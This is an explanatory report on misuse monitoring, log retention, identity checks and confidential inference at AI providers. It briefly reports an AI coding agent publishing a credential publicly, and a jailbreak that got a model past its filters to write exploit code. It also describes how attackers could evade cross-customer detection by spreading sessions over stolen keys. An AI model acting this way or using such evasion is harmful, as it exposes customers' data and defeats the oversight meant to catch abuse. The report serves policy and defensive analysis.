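With either system, the insurer's logs are also at risk from the attacker inside its network. If the attacker reaches the cloud account that holds them, they can read what the engineers have been typing, including any passwords, and perhaps delete the evidence against themselves. They could not have reached logs held by an AI company. A customer can reduce this risk by keeping the logs in a separate account with different administrators, though a small firm may not have enough staff to do this.

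### When the customer is the attacker

EFS works best when the customer is the victim, because its alerts go to the customer even when the customer is the attacker they are meant to expose.

Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which organisations may use EFS, but an approved organisation may still have dishonest employees. A dishonest engineer would normally risk being caught by the security team, but a member of that team could close a case about their own misuse. A company with enough staff can require two people to close each case.

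OpenAI's design handles a malicious customer better, since OpenAI gets a signal and can act on it without the customer's agreement. But the signal contains little information. An honest penetration-testing firm would repeatedly set off "intrusion, high" alerts, and so would a criminal group posing as one. OpenAI could ask for an explanation, but the customer chooses what to send, and a criminal could send a forged client contract and a selection of harmless conversations. OpenAI would then have to either tolerate repeated alerts from firms that look legitimate or suspend honest testers whose contracts forbid them to share client data. A tester suspended for this reason might well move to a local model, even though OpenAI never read their text.

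EFS suits honest testers better. A colleague who knows which client hired the tester, and for what, can dismiss a false alarm without showing the client's data to anyone outside the firm. The colleague will probably also judge the case more accurately than a reviewer at an AI company.

A customer who controls the storage might also try to alter the logs. Anthropic's documentation calls the stored material "Sealed Safety Data", which suggests some protection against tampering, but it doesn't define the term. OpenAI hasn't explained what happens if a customer deletes its logs before the software has searched them.

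Companies that build products on Claude for their own customers are an intermediate case. Two coding companies, Cognition and Factory, endorsed EFS in Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic says it is working to support such products. The attacker could be a user of the product, and the alert would then reach a company with good reason to cut that user off. The company could identify the user only if it had kept adequate records.

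### Attacks spread over several customers

Both AI companies justify monitoring partly by the need to connect activity across accounts. This is fairly easy when the accounts belong to one customer, because all the text is in the same storage. It's much harder across customers, because each has its own storage and keys.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the software raises an alert after six suspicious sessions. An attacker who runs ten sessions on one stolen key sets it off, but one who splits them evenly among keys stolen from five companies does not, because each company's logs show only two. This is plausible, since the hacktivist in Anthropic's September report was already rotating between stolen keys.

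An AI company could look for such attacks without storing prompts, for example by comparing the network addresses behind the requests, or short fingerprints of the activity, computed inside each customer's storage. Some of that information would have to leave the customer's control, and neither company has described an arrangement for this. OpenAI's signals would let it notice that five customers had intrusion alerts in the same week, but only if each customer's share of the attack was enough to trigger one. EFS would send any alerts to five separate security teams, and none would know about the other four.

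Under the default 30-day rule, Anthropic stores its direct customers' text itself and can search across all customers at once. Losing that search is probably the largest loss of detection in the new designs, and the loss grows as more customers switch. Attackers who know about it will have a reason to steal keys from many companies instead of one.

### What a small firm would pay

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storage, for reads and writes, and for data that leaves the provider's network.

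These bills should be modest. A firm with 20 developers who each send 500 requests a day through a coding agent would store about 4 gigabytes a day, or 120 gigabytes over 30 days. This assumes 400 kilobytes per request, because agents resend much of the conversation each time. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte, storage would cost about $2.40 a month. Egress could cost more. If software outside the provider's network reads each day's text once, at an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte, the firm would pay about $11 a month. If the software rereads the full 30 days every day, it would transfer 3,600 gigabytes a month, and the firm would pay about $324. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how often its software rereads the text.

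Staff time is the bigger burden. As Help Net Security warned security managers, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If the same firm runs 10,000 sessions a month and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, somebody has to investigate ten false alarms a month. A firm of 20 people can manage that at an hour each, but it would find it much harder to have someone available at night and at weekends, and the stolen-key example shows why that matters. Large banks already have teams for this. Gogia's comment about OpenAI's system, that ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer without removing it, applies to both systems.

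EFS customers also lose some features. According to Anthropic's documentation, its service for processing large batches of requests rejects new jobs under EFS, and its hosted agents won't run. On the covered models, customers that manage their own keys also can't use structured outputs, which force the model's answers into a fixed format. A small firm that built its product on one of these features would have to rewrite the product.

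### What the companies can still keep

US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse material, and its staff review them, even when the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). The systems can flag innocent images by mistake, so a children's hospital that uploads clinical photographs can't assume that nobody at OpenAI will see one.

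Even when a company has configured EFS properly, a single developer's use of ordinary product features can leave other text with Anthropic. If the developer uses Anthropic's code execution tool, which runs programs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic may keep the data from it for up to 30 days. Files uploaded through Anthropic's Files API stay until someone deletes them or they expire. The documentation warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. Newer versions of web search use code execution by default, so a developer has to change a setting to keep searches within the zero-retention terms.

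The arrangement also affects the customer's own employees. Under Legacy ZDR, the employer had a record of an employee's conversations only if it chose to keep one. Under EFS, the employer stores those conversations and receives alerts about them. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, so an employer could presumably keep it for longer than 30 days. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the "insider risk" monitoring that large companies already do. An employee who asked Claude about a medical problem on a work account might prefer that a stranger at Anthropic had the log rather than their manager. A court can also order the employer to produce whatever it has stored.

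### No published detection rate

Neither company appears to have published a detection rate for its system. Useful figures would include the share of staged multi-session attacks the software catches and the number of false alarms it raises. A comparison with a provider that searches every customer's text at once would show how much detection the companies give up for privacy. Without these figures, the companies' claims to combine ZDR with effective monitoring across requests are plausible but untested. Gogia considers the design perfectly feasible, because security companies have worked with such indirect indicators for a generation, but he thinks the difficulty is in verifying it.

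Customers could do some of this verification themselves. A company in the EFS beta could build a practice network, have its own testers attack it with Claude over ten sessions, and see whether it receives a Safety Case. It should ask Anthropic first, since the test would look exactly like a violation. Only large customers could easily afford this, and they have little incentive to publish a disappointing result about their own defences.

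### Who can use the new systems

The endorsements in Anthropic's announcement offer some evidence about why companies had objected to the June rule. One, evidently from Wells Fargo, welcomed that "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys" while Anthropic runs the detection. Stripe, a payments company, wrote that EFS would enable it to use the covered models. These companies accept automated monitoring of their prompts but wanted to keep the text themselves, so moving the storage removes a reason for customers like them to leave. Anthropic chose which quotes to print, so they can't show how common these views are, and neither AI company has published figures on how many customers came back.

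Both systems are for organisations the AI company considers eligible, and Anthropic's request page for EFS doesn't list the criteria. An independent researcher with a registered business and an API account might qualify but would have to set up the cloud storage and answer the alerts alone.

Neither system covers consumer plans, which leaves out many freelance bug hunters and volunteer software maintainers. The unpublished vulnerabilities they describe to a model are as sensitive as a bank's prompts.

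## Identity checks and the order to exclude foreign nationals

Stored prompts can show an AI company what someone did with an account, but not who that person was. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some users to prove their identity with a government document. These checks create a second store of sensitive data, and a leak of it would be harder to recover from than a leak of prompts, because people can't change their face or date of birth.

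### What a check collects

To verify their identity with Anthropic, an individual photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie, according to the company's *Identity verification on Claude*. Its privacy policy lists the resulting data: an image of the document, the details printed on it (such as the ID number and date of birth), a photo or video of the user, the result of the check, and sometimes a face template. A face template is a set of measurements that software uses to compare two pictures of a face. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative also shows their own ID.

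OpenAI asks for much the same. According to its help page, *API Organization Verification*, a business may also have to provide a tax number, official documents and a description of how it intends to use the models. OpenAI may check these against business registers or tax records.

Both companies use an outside firm, Persona, to check documents. Anthropic sets the rules for the data, but Persona holds the images. Anthropic's staff can open the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, and Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems. An intruder in Anthropic's storage therefore wouldn't find passport images, though one who stole the login of an employee with access to the records might reach them through Persona.

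Anthropic doesn't publish how long Persona keeps the documents. An earlier version of the help page said Persona would delete them within limits Anthropic had set, but it didn't give the limits, and the current version omits that sentence. According to the Miami Herald, a spokesperson asked by TechCrunch did not say when deletion happens. The Herald also notes that the games company Roblox, another Persona client, says it deletes images immediately after processing. OpenAI's retention period is up to a year, and Persona's maximum for any client is three years.

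The retention period determines how many documents a thief can take at once. A company that verifies 10,000 people a month (an invented figure) holds about 330 documents at any time if it deletes each one after a day, 120,000 if it keeps them for a year, and 360,000 if it keeps them for Persona's maximum period.

### When the companies ask

OpenAI introduced its organisation check in April 2025 as a condition for using its most advanced models through the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers misused its API. Some developers suspected that it mainly wanted to stop rivals from training models on its outputs. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the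 check to also help block developers from hostile countries. The check could serve all three purposes.

OpenAI now says it may require verification for certain products, features, models or programmes. Users who aren't approved keep the access they already had, so those who refuse can keep their accounts but can't use the newer models.

Anthropic started asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026, as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported. The company published a new "Verification Data" provision in its privacy policy on 8 June, effective 8 July. The new policy applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Businesses can also face checks, but under their own contracts.

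The policy says only that checks happen in "certain circumstances". The help page adds that a user may see a prompt when opening certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic has also presented the check as a way for users it has flagged but not banned to appeal. That is better for the user than an immediate ban, but a user whose account is at stake has little choice about verifying, even though the policy describes it as something users "choose" to do. Anthropic hasn't explained what gets an account flagged. If its misuse filters play a part, security researchers will probably have to show ID more often than most people.

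The help page and the policy also differ on what Anthropic can do with the data. On the help page, Anthropic promises to use it only to confirm who someone is and to share it outside the verification process only when legally required. The policy lists Verification Data among the data Anthropic uses to investigate abuse and security problems. It also lets the company share personal data with authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or address illegal activity. The change may be smaller than it looks. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that the old policy already allowed disclosure "to assist in investigations". Still, a user who reads only the help page would expect Anthropic to wait for a legal demand, which the policy doesn't require.

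### The Persona controversy

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers reported that Persona had left source maps on a public web address built for government customers. Source maps let anyone reconstruct a website's readable code. The researchers found 53 megabytes of code, with 269 kinds of check. Some compared a selfie with pictures of politicians, and others could file reports on suspicious transactions with FinCEN, the US agency that investigates money laundering. The researchers also found that a service called "openai-watchlistdb" had been running since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told its users about identity verification.

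Harris (2026), writing for Persona, acknowledged the mistake but said it exposed no secrets or customer data. Discord, a chat platform that had been testing Persona for age checks, dropped it after the reports. According to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI remained a customer. Anthropic started using Persona two months later.

One of the researchers published ten emails exchanged with Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, in *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026). Song said the OpenAI service compares only a name, birth date and country with public sanctions lists, stores nothing and contains no code for processing faces. He also denied that Persona sends OpenAI users' data to FinCEN. He said the alarming features were in the code because every client's version of the website shares the same code, including features most clients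 can't use.

This explanation is plausible because many software companies work this way, but vmfunc could confirm only that the service existed and how long it had been running. By vmfunc's count, Song fully answered six of 18 questions and partly answered three. The questions he didn't fully answer included whether police can get data about people who fail a check. Song volunteered that more than 99% of matches on Persona's watchlists are false. Those watchlists include lists of politically exposed people, which OpenAI doesn't use. He wrote that in banking, a false match can hold up an account until somebody resolves it. The emails don't show what OpenAI does when one of its users matches a watchlist.

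Persona then arranged for Trail of Bits, a security firm, to review its code. Song (2026), in *An independent code review of Persona’s data practices*, reports that the reviewers spent three engineering weeks on it, with access to the source code and its full history, internal documents and a live test system. They tested specific claims that Song had made and found no evidence against them. They found no hidden access for law enforcement and no transfer of face data to police or financial databases, and they confirmed that the code limits the retention of biometric data to three years.

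The review is better evidence than Song's emails, because outsiders read the code. But Persona commissioned it, chose the claims, and didn't let the reviewers see any customer data. Song concedes that a company determined to hide something could do so outside the code. The review can't show how long Persona keeps a particular Claude user's passport, because each client sets its own period within the limit. The finding about hidden access doesn't rule out access through an ordinary court order.

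A discrepancy in the stated retention periods is only partly resolved. In a February article for DL News, Craig quoted the researchers asking why OpenAI gave a retention period of up to a year when the code allowed three years for biometric data and kept government IDs "permanently". Song replied that Persona's maximum is three years and that OpenAI's shorter period takes precedence. His summary of the review confirms the three-year limit for biometric data but doesn't mention one for images of documents.

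### A real name attached to sensitive work

An identity check lets the AI company connect an account's prompts to a particular person with much more confidence. A paying customer's bank card already gives the company a name, but the card can belong to an employer, and a free account may have only a throwaway email address behind it. If the person studies flaws in hospital equipment, the prompts might describe an unpublished flaw, and anyone who obtained both the prompts and the identity documents would know whom to pressure for the rest. Keeping the documents at Persona and the prompts at Anthropic offers some protection against theft, but less against a court, which can demand both.

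The Persona affair shows what can happen when names become attached to contested work. The researchers' first post listed people named in code comments. Song wrote that some were interns or recent graduates and that they were receiving violent threats, and vmfunc removed the names. vmfunc, who publishes under a pseudonym, described similar harassment after earlier publications. After an identity check, a pseudonym protects its user only as long as the company and its suppliers keep the real name secret.

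Other people are willing to take the check but can't pass it. Both companies reject digital driving licences, scans and expired documents. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and locked, so the developer could not try again with a passport. In another thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asks whether a Russian passport disqualifies its holder even if they live outside Russia. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details about a decision. Anthropic allows several attempts and then invites the user to contact support.

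OpenAI's limit on how often one person can verify creates a different problem. A freelance penetration tester may want a separate account for each client to keep the clients' data separate, but the current rule lets the tester verify only one account.

### What checks do against misuse

The best argument for identity checks is that they make bans last. A banned user can open another account in minutes if all it takes is an email address. If each account requires a different passport, the user has to find somebody else's. Requiring a different passport for each account also makes it harder for an attacker to spread suspicious questions over several accounts, which is one of the problems that storing prompts is supposed to solve. Identity checks can therefore replace a little of the logging, although neither company has offered to log less in exchange for them.

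Identity checks also let the company give investigators a name instead of an email address after a serious attack, and people who know this may be less willing to try one. Deterrence probably works best on people with something to lose, such as an employee tempted to misuse a work account. The students in Changsha whose hacking campaign Anthropic disrupted would have had to borrow or forge an identity, which might have slowed them down.

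Identity checks don't stop someone from using a stolen API key, because the key belongs to a customer who has already passed. They also can't show what a user intends. A criminal and a penetration tester may both have valid passports, so the schemes that vet people for cyber work ask about the work as well. Finally, people can buy verified accounts or pay someone else to verify for them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published evidence that its checks reduced misuse. A useful comparison would be the share of banned users who come back, before and after the check became compulsory.

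### How many people refuse or fail

There appear to be no public figures on how many people decline or fail an identity check, only anecdotal evidence. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports complaints about Anthropic's policy, but we can't tell from complaints how many people left. In *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, an OpenAI representative acknowledged faults in the 2025 process, including that the button for requesting a new link might not work. Some early failures were therefore unrelated to the user's documents.

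Some people who refuse verification describe their plans in a forum thread, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*. One developer planned to wait until GPT-5 was generally available. Another leaned towards giving up OpenAI because other AI companies didn't ask for a photo. A German customer of a chatbot service built on OpenAI's models had paid for a year in advance, could use only GPT-4 models without verification, and mentioned using Claude and Gemini for other work. None of them describes moving to a model on their own hardware. These are a few annoyed people on one forum, so we can't tell from them what refusers typically do. Anyone who chose Claude to avoid showing ID may since have had to show it there, to the same verification firm.

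If the companies do publish figures, they should count people who refuse the identity check separately from people who try it and fail. Those who refuse object to being identified, whereas the Taiwanese developer was willing to be identified and lost access anyway. Better software could fix that kind of failure without a change in policy.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Neither company's identity check was designed to establish nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched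 both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the US Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the department sent it. The order could apply within the United States because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export.

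The government was concerned about a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

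The order's legal basis was also disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the same bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still before Congress. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

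### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. Anthropic's existing identity check wouldn't have reliably identified foreign nationals either. Anthropic had asked only some users to take it, and it accepts driving licences, which US states also issue to foreigners and which often don't show citizenship. Even a foreign passport might not show that the order covered its holder. Mayer Brown describes the order as covering any "foreign person", a term that in US export rules generally excludes permanent residents.

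The number of users would have made this harder. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the company had checked 100 million of them and the software had wrongly rejected 1%, a million eligible users would have had to try again or have a person review their case.

Business accounts were probably the hardest case. An organisation's identity check covers the representative who completes it, but requests may come from hundreds of employees, customers of a product built on Claude, or software agents acting for any of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to work out which foreign nationals could reach the models, including indirectly through internal tools. To keep serving only permitted users, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship or residence status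 of the person behind each request, which is far more information than catching misuse requires.

The government found a more practical method for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. According to Mayer Brown, this also covered the organisations' foreign employees. Because the department had vetted the organisations, nobody had to check each employee's nationality.

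### How access returned

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide from 1 July. Bove (2026) confirms the global return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Some websites claim that access resumed on 18 June and that it came with nationality checks, but both claims are wrong.

Anthropic's published commitments don't include checking nationality. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. DW also lists reporting malicious activity to the US government among the conditions. Anthropic's description refers to techniques and patterns, and doesn't make clear whether the company would ever pass on the names of users involved.

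Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to the older Opus 4.8. Users who switched tools in June had lost legal access, and those who switched in July may have been tired of refusals, so the usage figures from those weeks don't by themselves show that people left because of identity checks.

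According to DW, the government can reimpose the controls. An AI company that expects another such order has a commercial reason to record its customers' citizenship in advance, so that it could keep serving its American users. It could avoid storing passports if users could prove their citizenship without handing them over.

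## Confidential computing and anonymous credentials

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider promises not to retain the customer's data, but the customer normally can't check this. Two technologies could replace part of that promise with evidence. Confidential computing hides the text from the machine's operator, and anonymous credentials hide the user's name. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published a test of how well such promises work without these technologies.

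### Two million prompts with bait in them

Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a canary token, a fake secret that alerts its owner when somebody uses it. The tokens included keys for Amazon's cloud, hostnames, web addresses and passwords that existed nowhere else (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*). The Amazon keys belonged to empty accounts, so a thief gained nothing by logging in, but the login showed that somebody had read the prompt. Each secret appeared in only one request, so the team could tell which route had leaked it.

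Many developers buy access to models through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many companies hosting them. Those companies may forward it again, and every company along the way can read the whole prompt and response. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) traced about 2,000 routes and found that one router was passing traffic to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed, and that several hundred routes ran through a system nobody could identify.

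*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that intruders breached three providers and stole prompts, and that zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings were ignored. None of the providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) adds that at one provider, the intruders took every request the team sent during several short periods. At the other two, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. A couple of hundred stolen keys were used for tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems, some within hours. The team also found a resale marketplace that gives each request to the cheapest seller. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, read the prompts and tried to log into the team's test servers.

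Some leaks did not involve theft. One Chinese AI lab's systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". Dragos didn't name the lab. On 24 November, the Chinese developer MiniMax announced that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and automatically visited some of those addresses. It turned the system off on the affected routes, deleted the addresses and said it had found no other disclosure to third parties. If MiniMax was the lab Dragos described, the leak came from a security measure that overrode customers' privacy settings.

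The router OpenRouter responded quickly, announcing in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model), some only as a precaution. The research did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

### What the bait can't show

The study detects only readers who act on what they read. It misses anyone who copies a prompt but never tries the key, so its count of leaks is a minimum.

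A stolen ZDR prompt also doesn't prove that the provider broke its contract, because an intruder on a live server can copy prompts as they arrive.

Dragos chose which routes to test, so its results don't measure the risk to an average customer. Some large US providers fetched a web address again after the request in its tests, but the results aren't evidence that anyone has stolen stored prompts from Anthropic or OpenAI.

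The results matter most for users who leave those companies. Someone who objects to Anthropic's 30-day rule and buys a Chinese model from a cheap reseller may end up with less privacy than before. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes a leak at Together AI, a US company that hosts other developers' models. An AI coding agent had published a credential in a public code repository, and an outsider used it to download samples of prompts sent to three Chinese models, then tested the secrets in them. Self-hosting avoids these risks, but the cheapest complete machine Dragos suggested costs $6,950, and Dragos thought most teams could justify it only for their most sensitive work.

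### How confidential computing works

As Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains, ordinary encryption doesn't cover a prompt while the model processes it. Confidential computing does, using processors that encrypt a region of memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. Engineers call such a region a trusted execution environment. A request with misuse monitoring could go through these steps:

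1. The user's software encrypts the prompt with a new key and keeps the key.
2. The protected machine sends an attestation, a certificate that its processor has signed. The attestation contains a fingerprint of the software the machine has loaded, and a public key whose private half stays inside the machine.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one published for code that outsiders have inspected. Changing even one character of the code would change the fingerprint.
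4. If they match, the user's software releases the prompt's key, encrypted so that only that machine can open it.
5. The machine decrypts the prompt in protected memory and runs the model. A misuse classifier runs beside the model and reads the same text.
6. The answer goes back to the user encrypted. If the classifier flags something, the AI company receives only a safety signal, such as a category and a severity.

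An AI company can also use the fourth step to protect its model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that releases the key to a model's weights only after attestation succeeds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers protecting both user data and models. AI companies have a reason to build these systems even if few customers ask for them, because a leading model's weights would be very valuable to a thief.

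Speed probably isn't the main obstacle. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype and tests it with a small Llama model on Intel and Nvidia hardware. The prototype's own checks added less than 10% to the time the graphics processor spent on each request. That figure excludes the slowdown from the protected hardware, and the overhead could differ for a leading model spread over many processors.

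### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI introduced a version of this, Private Inference, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. OpenAI promises that prompts and responses stay encrypted inside "attested confidential environments" that others can verify. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's product page lists Private Inference as an alpha version with no published price.

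Private Inference is half of a package called Private Intelligence. The other half is ZDR with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for monitoring misuse while the customer keeps the logs. Together they could cover all six steps, but it is unclear from accounts of the pilot whether the misuse software already runs inside the protected hardware. If it runs elsewhere, the text has to leave the protected machine to be searched, and the customer has to trust another system.

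In the abstract of a conference talk, Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support safety measures as well as privacy, and that safety doesn't need broad access to users' data. The argument is sound for software that detects known kinds of attack, but weaker for new kinds, because people usually have to read a few examples before they can write a classifier for them.

### What a user can check

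*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how outside auditors can do most of the checking. If the provider publishes its source code, an auditor can build the program, calculate its fingerprint and compare that with the attestation. Public logs of past attestations let the auditor check later what was running on a given day. Few customers will do this themselves, but it may be enough if some competent auditors do, because swapping in different code would leave a record.

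The same design would have stopped some of the leaks Dragos found. A reseller would pass on a prompt it couldn't read. If the inspected code stored no prompts, a leaked credential would expose none. An auditor reading the code could also have found a routine that copied web addresses out of ZDR requests.

Attestation doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a bug in the approved code. It shows which program a machine has loaded, and a program with an undiscovered bug still has a valid fingerprint. On 8 November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and took control of a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

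Miller also reports, citing a post on X, that the three providers OpenRouter removed apparently included Phala, which runs only protected hardware. OpenRouter hasn't named the three, though it links to an incident report from Phala. Miller estimates that such providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one of the three removals would be a surprisingly large share. With only three cases, this could be chance, and a removal doesn't show that the hardware failed.

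### What still rests on trust

Users have to trust the hardware. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on Intel's and AMD's protected environments that feeds old encrypted data back to the processor. The attacker must control the server and attach a device to its memory. A remote hacker would struggle to do that, but the data centre's owner, one of the parties confidential computing is supposed to keep out, could do it easily. The technology therefore does more for a customer worried about remote hackers than for one worried about the AI company or a government that can compel it.

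Updates are another problem. An AI company may change its software every week, and each version has a new fingerprint. The user's software can refuse every version that no outsider has reviewed, but this would delay urgent security fixes. It can instead accept any version the company enters in a public log, but then the log will show a bad update only after it has processed some prompts. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to open the full code of its confidential service to independent auditors, but the auditors would have to keep up with every release.

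The classifier is probably the hardest part to check. A fingerprint can prove that the same classifier ran for every customer, but it doesn't reveal what the classifier flags. An AI company has good reason to keep those details secret, since attackers could practise evading a published classifier.

They can at least limit what it reports. A signal with 16 possible categories and four levels of severity, for example, allows 64 possible messages, or 6 bits of information. A classifier secretly designed to leak a 128-bit key would need at least 22 such alerts (ignoring tricks such as varying their timing), and a customer would probably notice. If each alert also included a one-paragraph description of the user's project, a single alert could leak the whole key. The published code should therefore specify the size of the signal, and customers should object if it grows.

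### A token without a name

Even if nobody can read the text, the AI company knows whose account sent it. An anonymous credential lets users prove that they have passed a check without revealing who they are. The cryptographer David Chaum published the basic method, called a blind signature, in the early 1980s as a way to make untraceable payments.

Suppose a professional association vets a penetration tester by checking their passport and employment, and keeps both records itself. The tester's software then creates a token, which is a large random number, and disguises it by multiplying it by another number. The association signs the disguised token. The software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a token the association has never seen.

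Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the arithmetic also works with small ones. The association publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 27th power and taking the remainder after dividing by 55. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 55 and seeing whether the remainder is the token.

The tester's software picks the token 8 and the blinding number 2. It calculates 8 × 2³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9, and sends the 9 to the association. The association raises 9 to the 27th power and returns the remainder, 4. The software divides 4 by the blinding number and gets 2, which is a valid signature on the token because 2³ = 8. The association has seen only 9 and 4, and other tokens with other blinding numbers would also have produced 9, so it can't recognise the 8 when somebody uses it.

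The tester now sends the AI company the token and its signature. The company learns that the association vetted this person, and it adds the token to a list so that nobody can use it twice. The association can also limit each member to 30 days of access a month by signing 30 one-day tokens for them. If it expels someone, it stops signing for them, and their leftover tokens expire when it changes its signing key at the end of the month.

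The method can fail to protect users even if the mathematics is sound. A token from an association of 5,000 members hides its holder among 5,000 people, but one that also certified "hospital equipment, Portugal" might hide them among three. A dishonest association could mark one member's tokens by using a special key for that member, so everyone has to check that they were given the same key. The tester's internet address and bank card can also identify them. For the address problem, OpenGradient's *Private inference* describes a relay that receives the user's address but only encrypted text.

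OpenGradient sells this service, which includes models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies presumably still receive readable prompts, but under OpenGradient's account. If one of them suspended that account over one user's misuse, every other user would lose access to that company's models too.

### Bans and payments without a name

Single-use tokens limit how much someone can do, but they don't support a lasting ban. If an AI company catches a tester attacking a hospital, it can cancel that day's token, but the tester can return the next day with a new one. The company doesn't know who the tester is, and the association can't identify the tester from the token, even though it has the tester's name.

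One solution is a fixed pseudonym for each service. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain et al., 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym at every service, so services can't combine their records. An association could use the same design to certify that someone is a vetted researcher. The AI company could then ban the pseudonym, and the holder couldn't get another from the same association. A government could also certify that someone is a citizen, which would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had to exclude foreign nationals.

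In *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026), Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, who work on the Ethereum blockchain, suggest another kind of penalty, the loss of a deposit. Users deposit money and then pay for requests anonymously with single-use tickets. Each ticket has its own straight line, which crosses the vertical axis at the user's secret key, and each request publishes one other point on its ticket's line. A single point doesn't reveal the key, because any number of lines pass through it. But if someone spends the same ticket on two different requests, they publish two points on one line, such as (2, 13) and (5, 22). Anyone can then work out that the line crosses the axis at 7, and use that key to claim the deposit.

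Cryptography can prove that someone spent a ticket twice, but not that they wrote malware. Crapis and Buterin propose a second deposit for breaches of the rules. The AI company can destroy this deposit but not keep it, so it doesn't profit from false accusations. An honest tester could still lose money to a faulty classifier, and a well-funded attacker might treat the deposit as a business expense.

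### An alarm about an unnamed user

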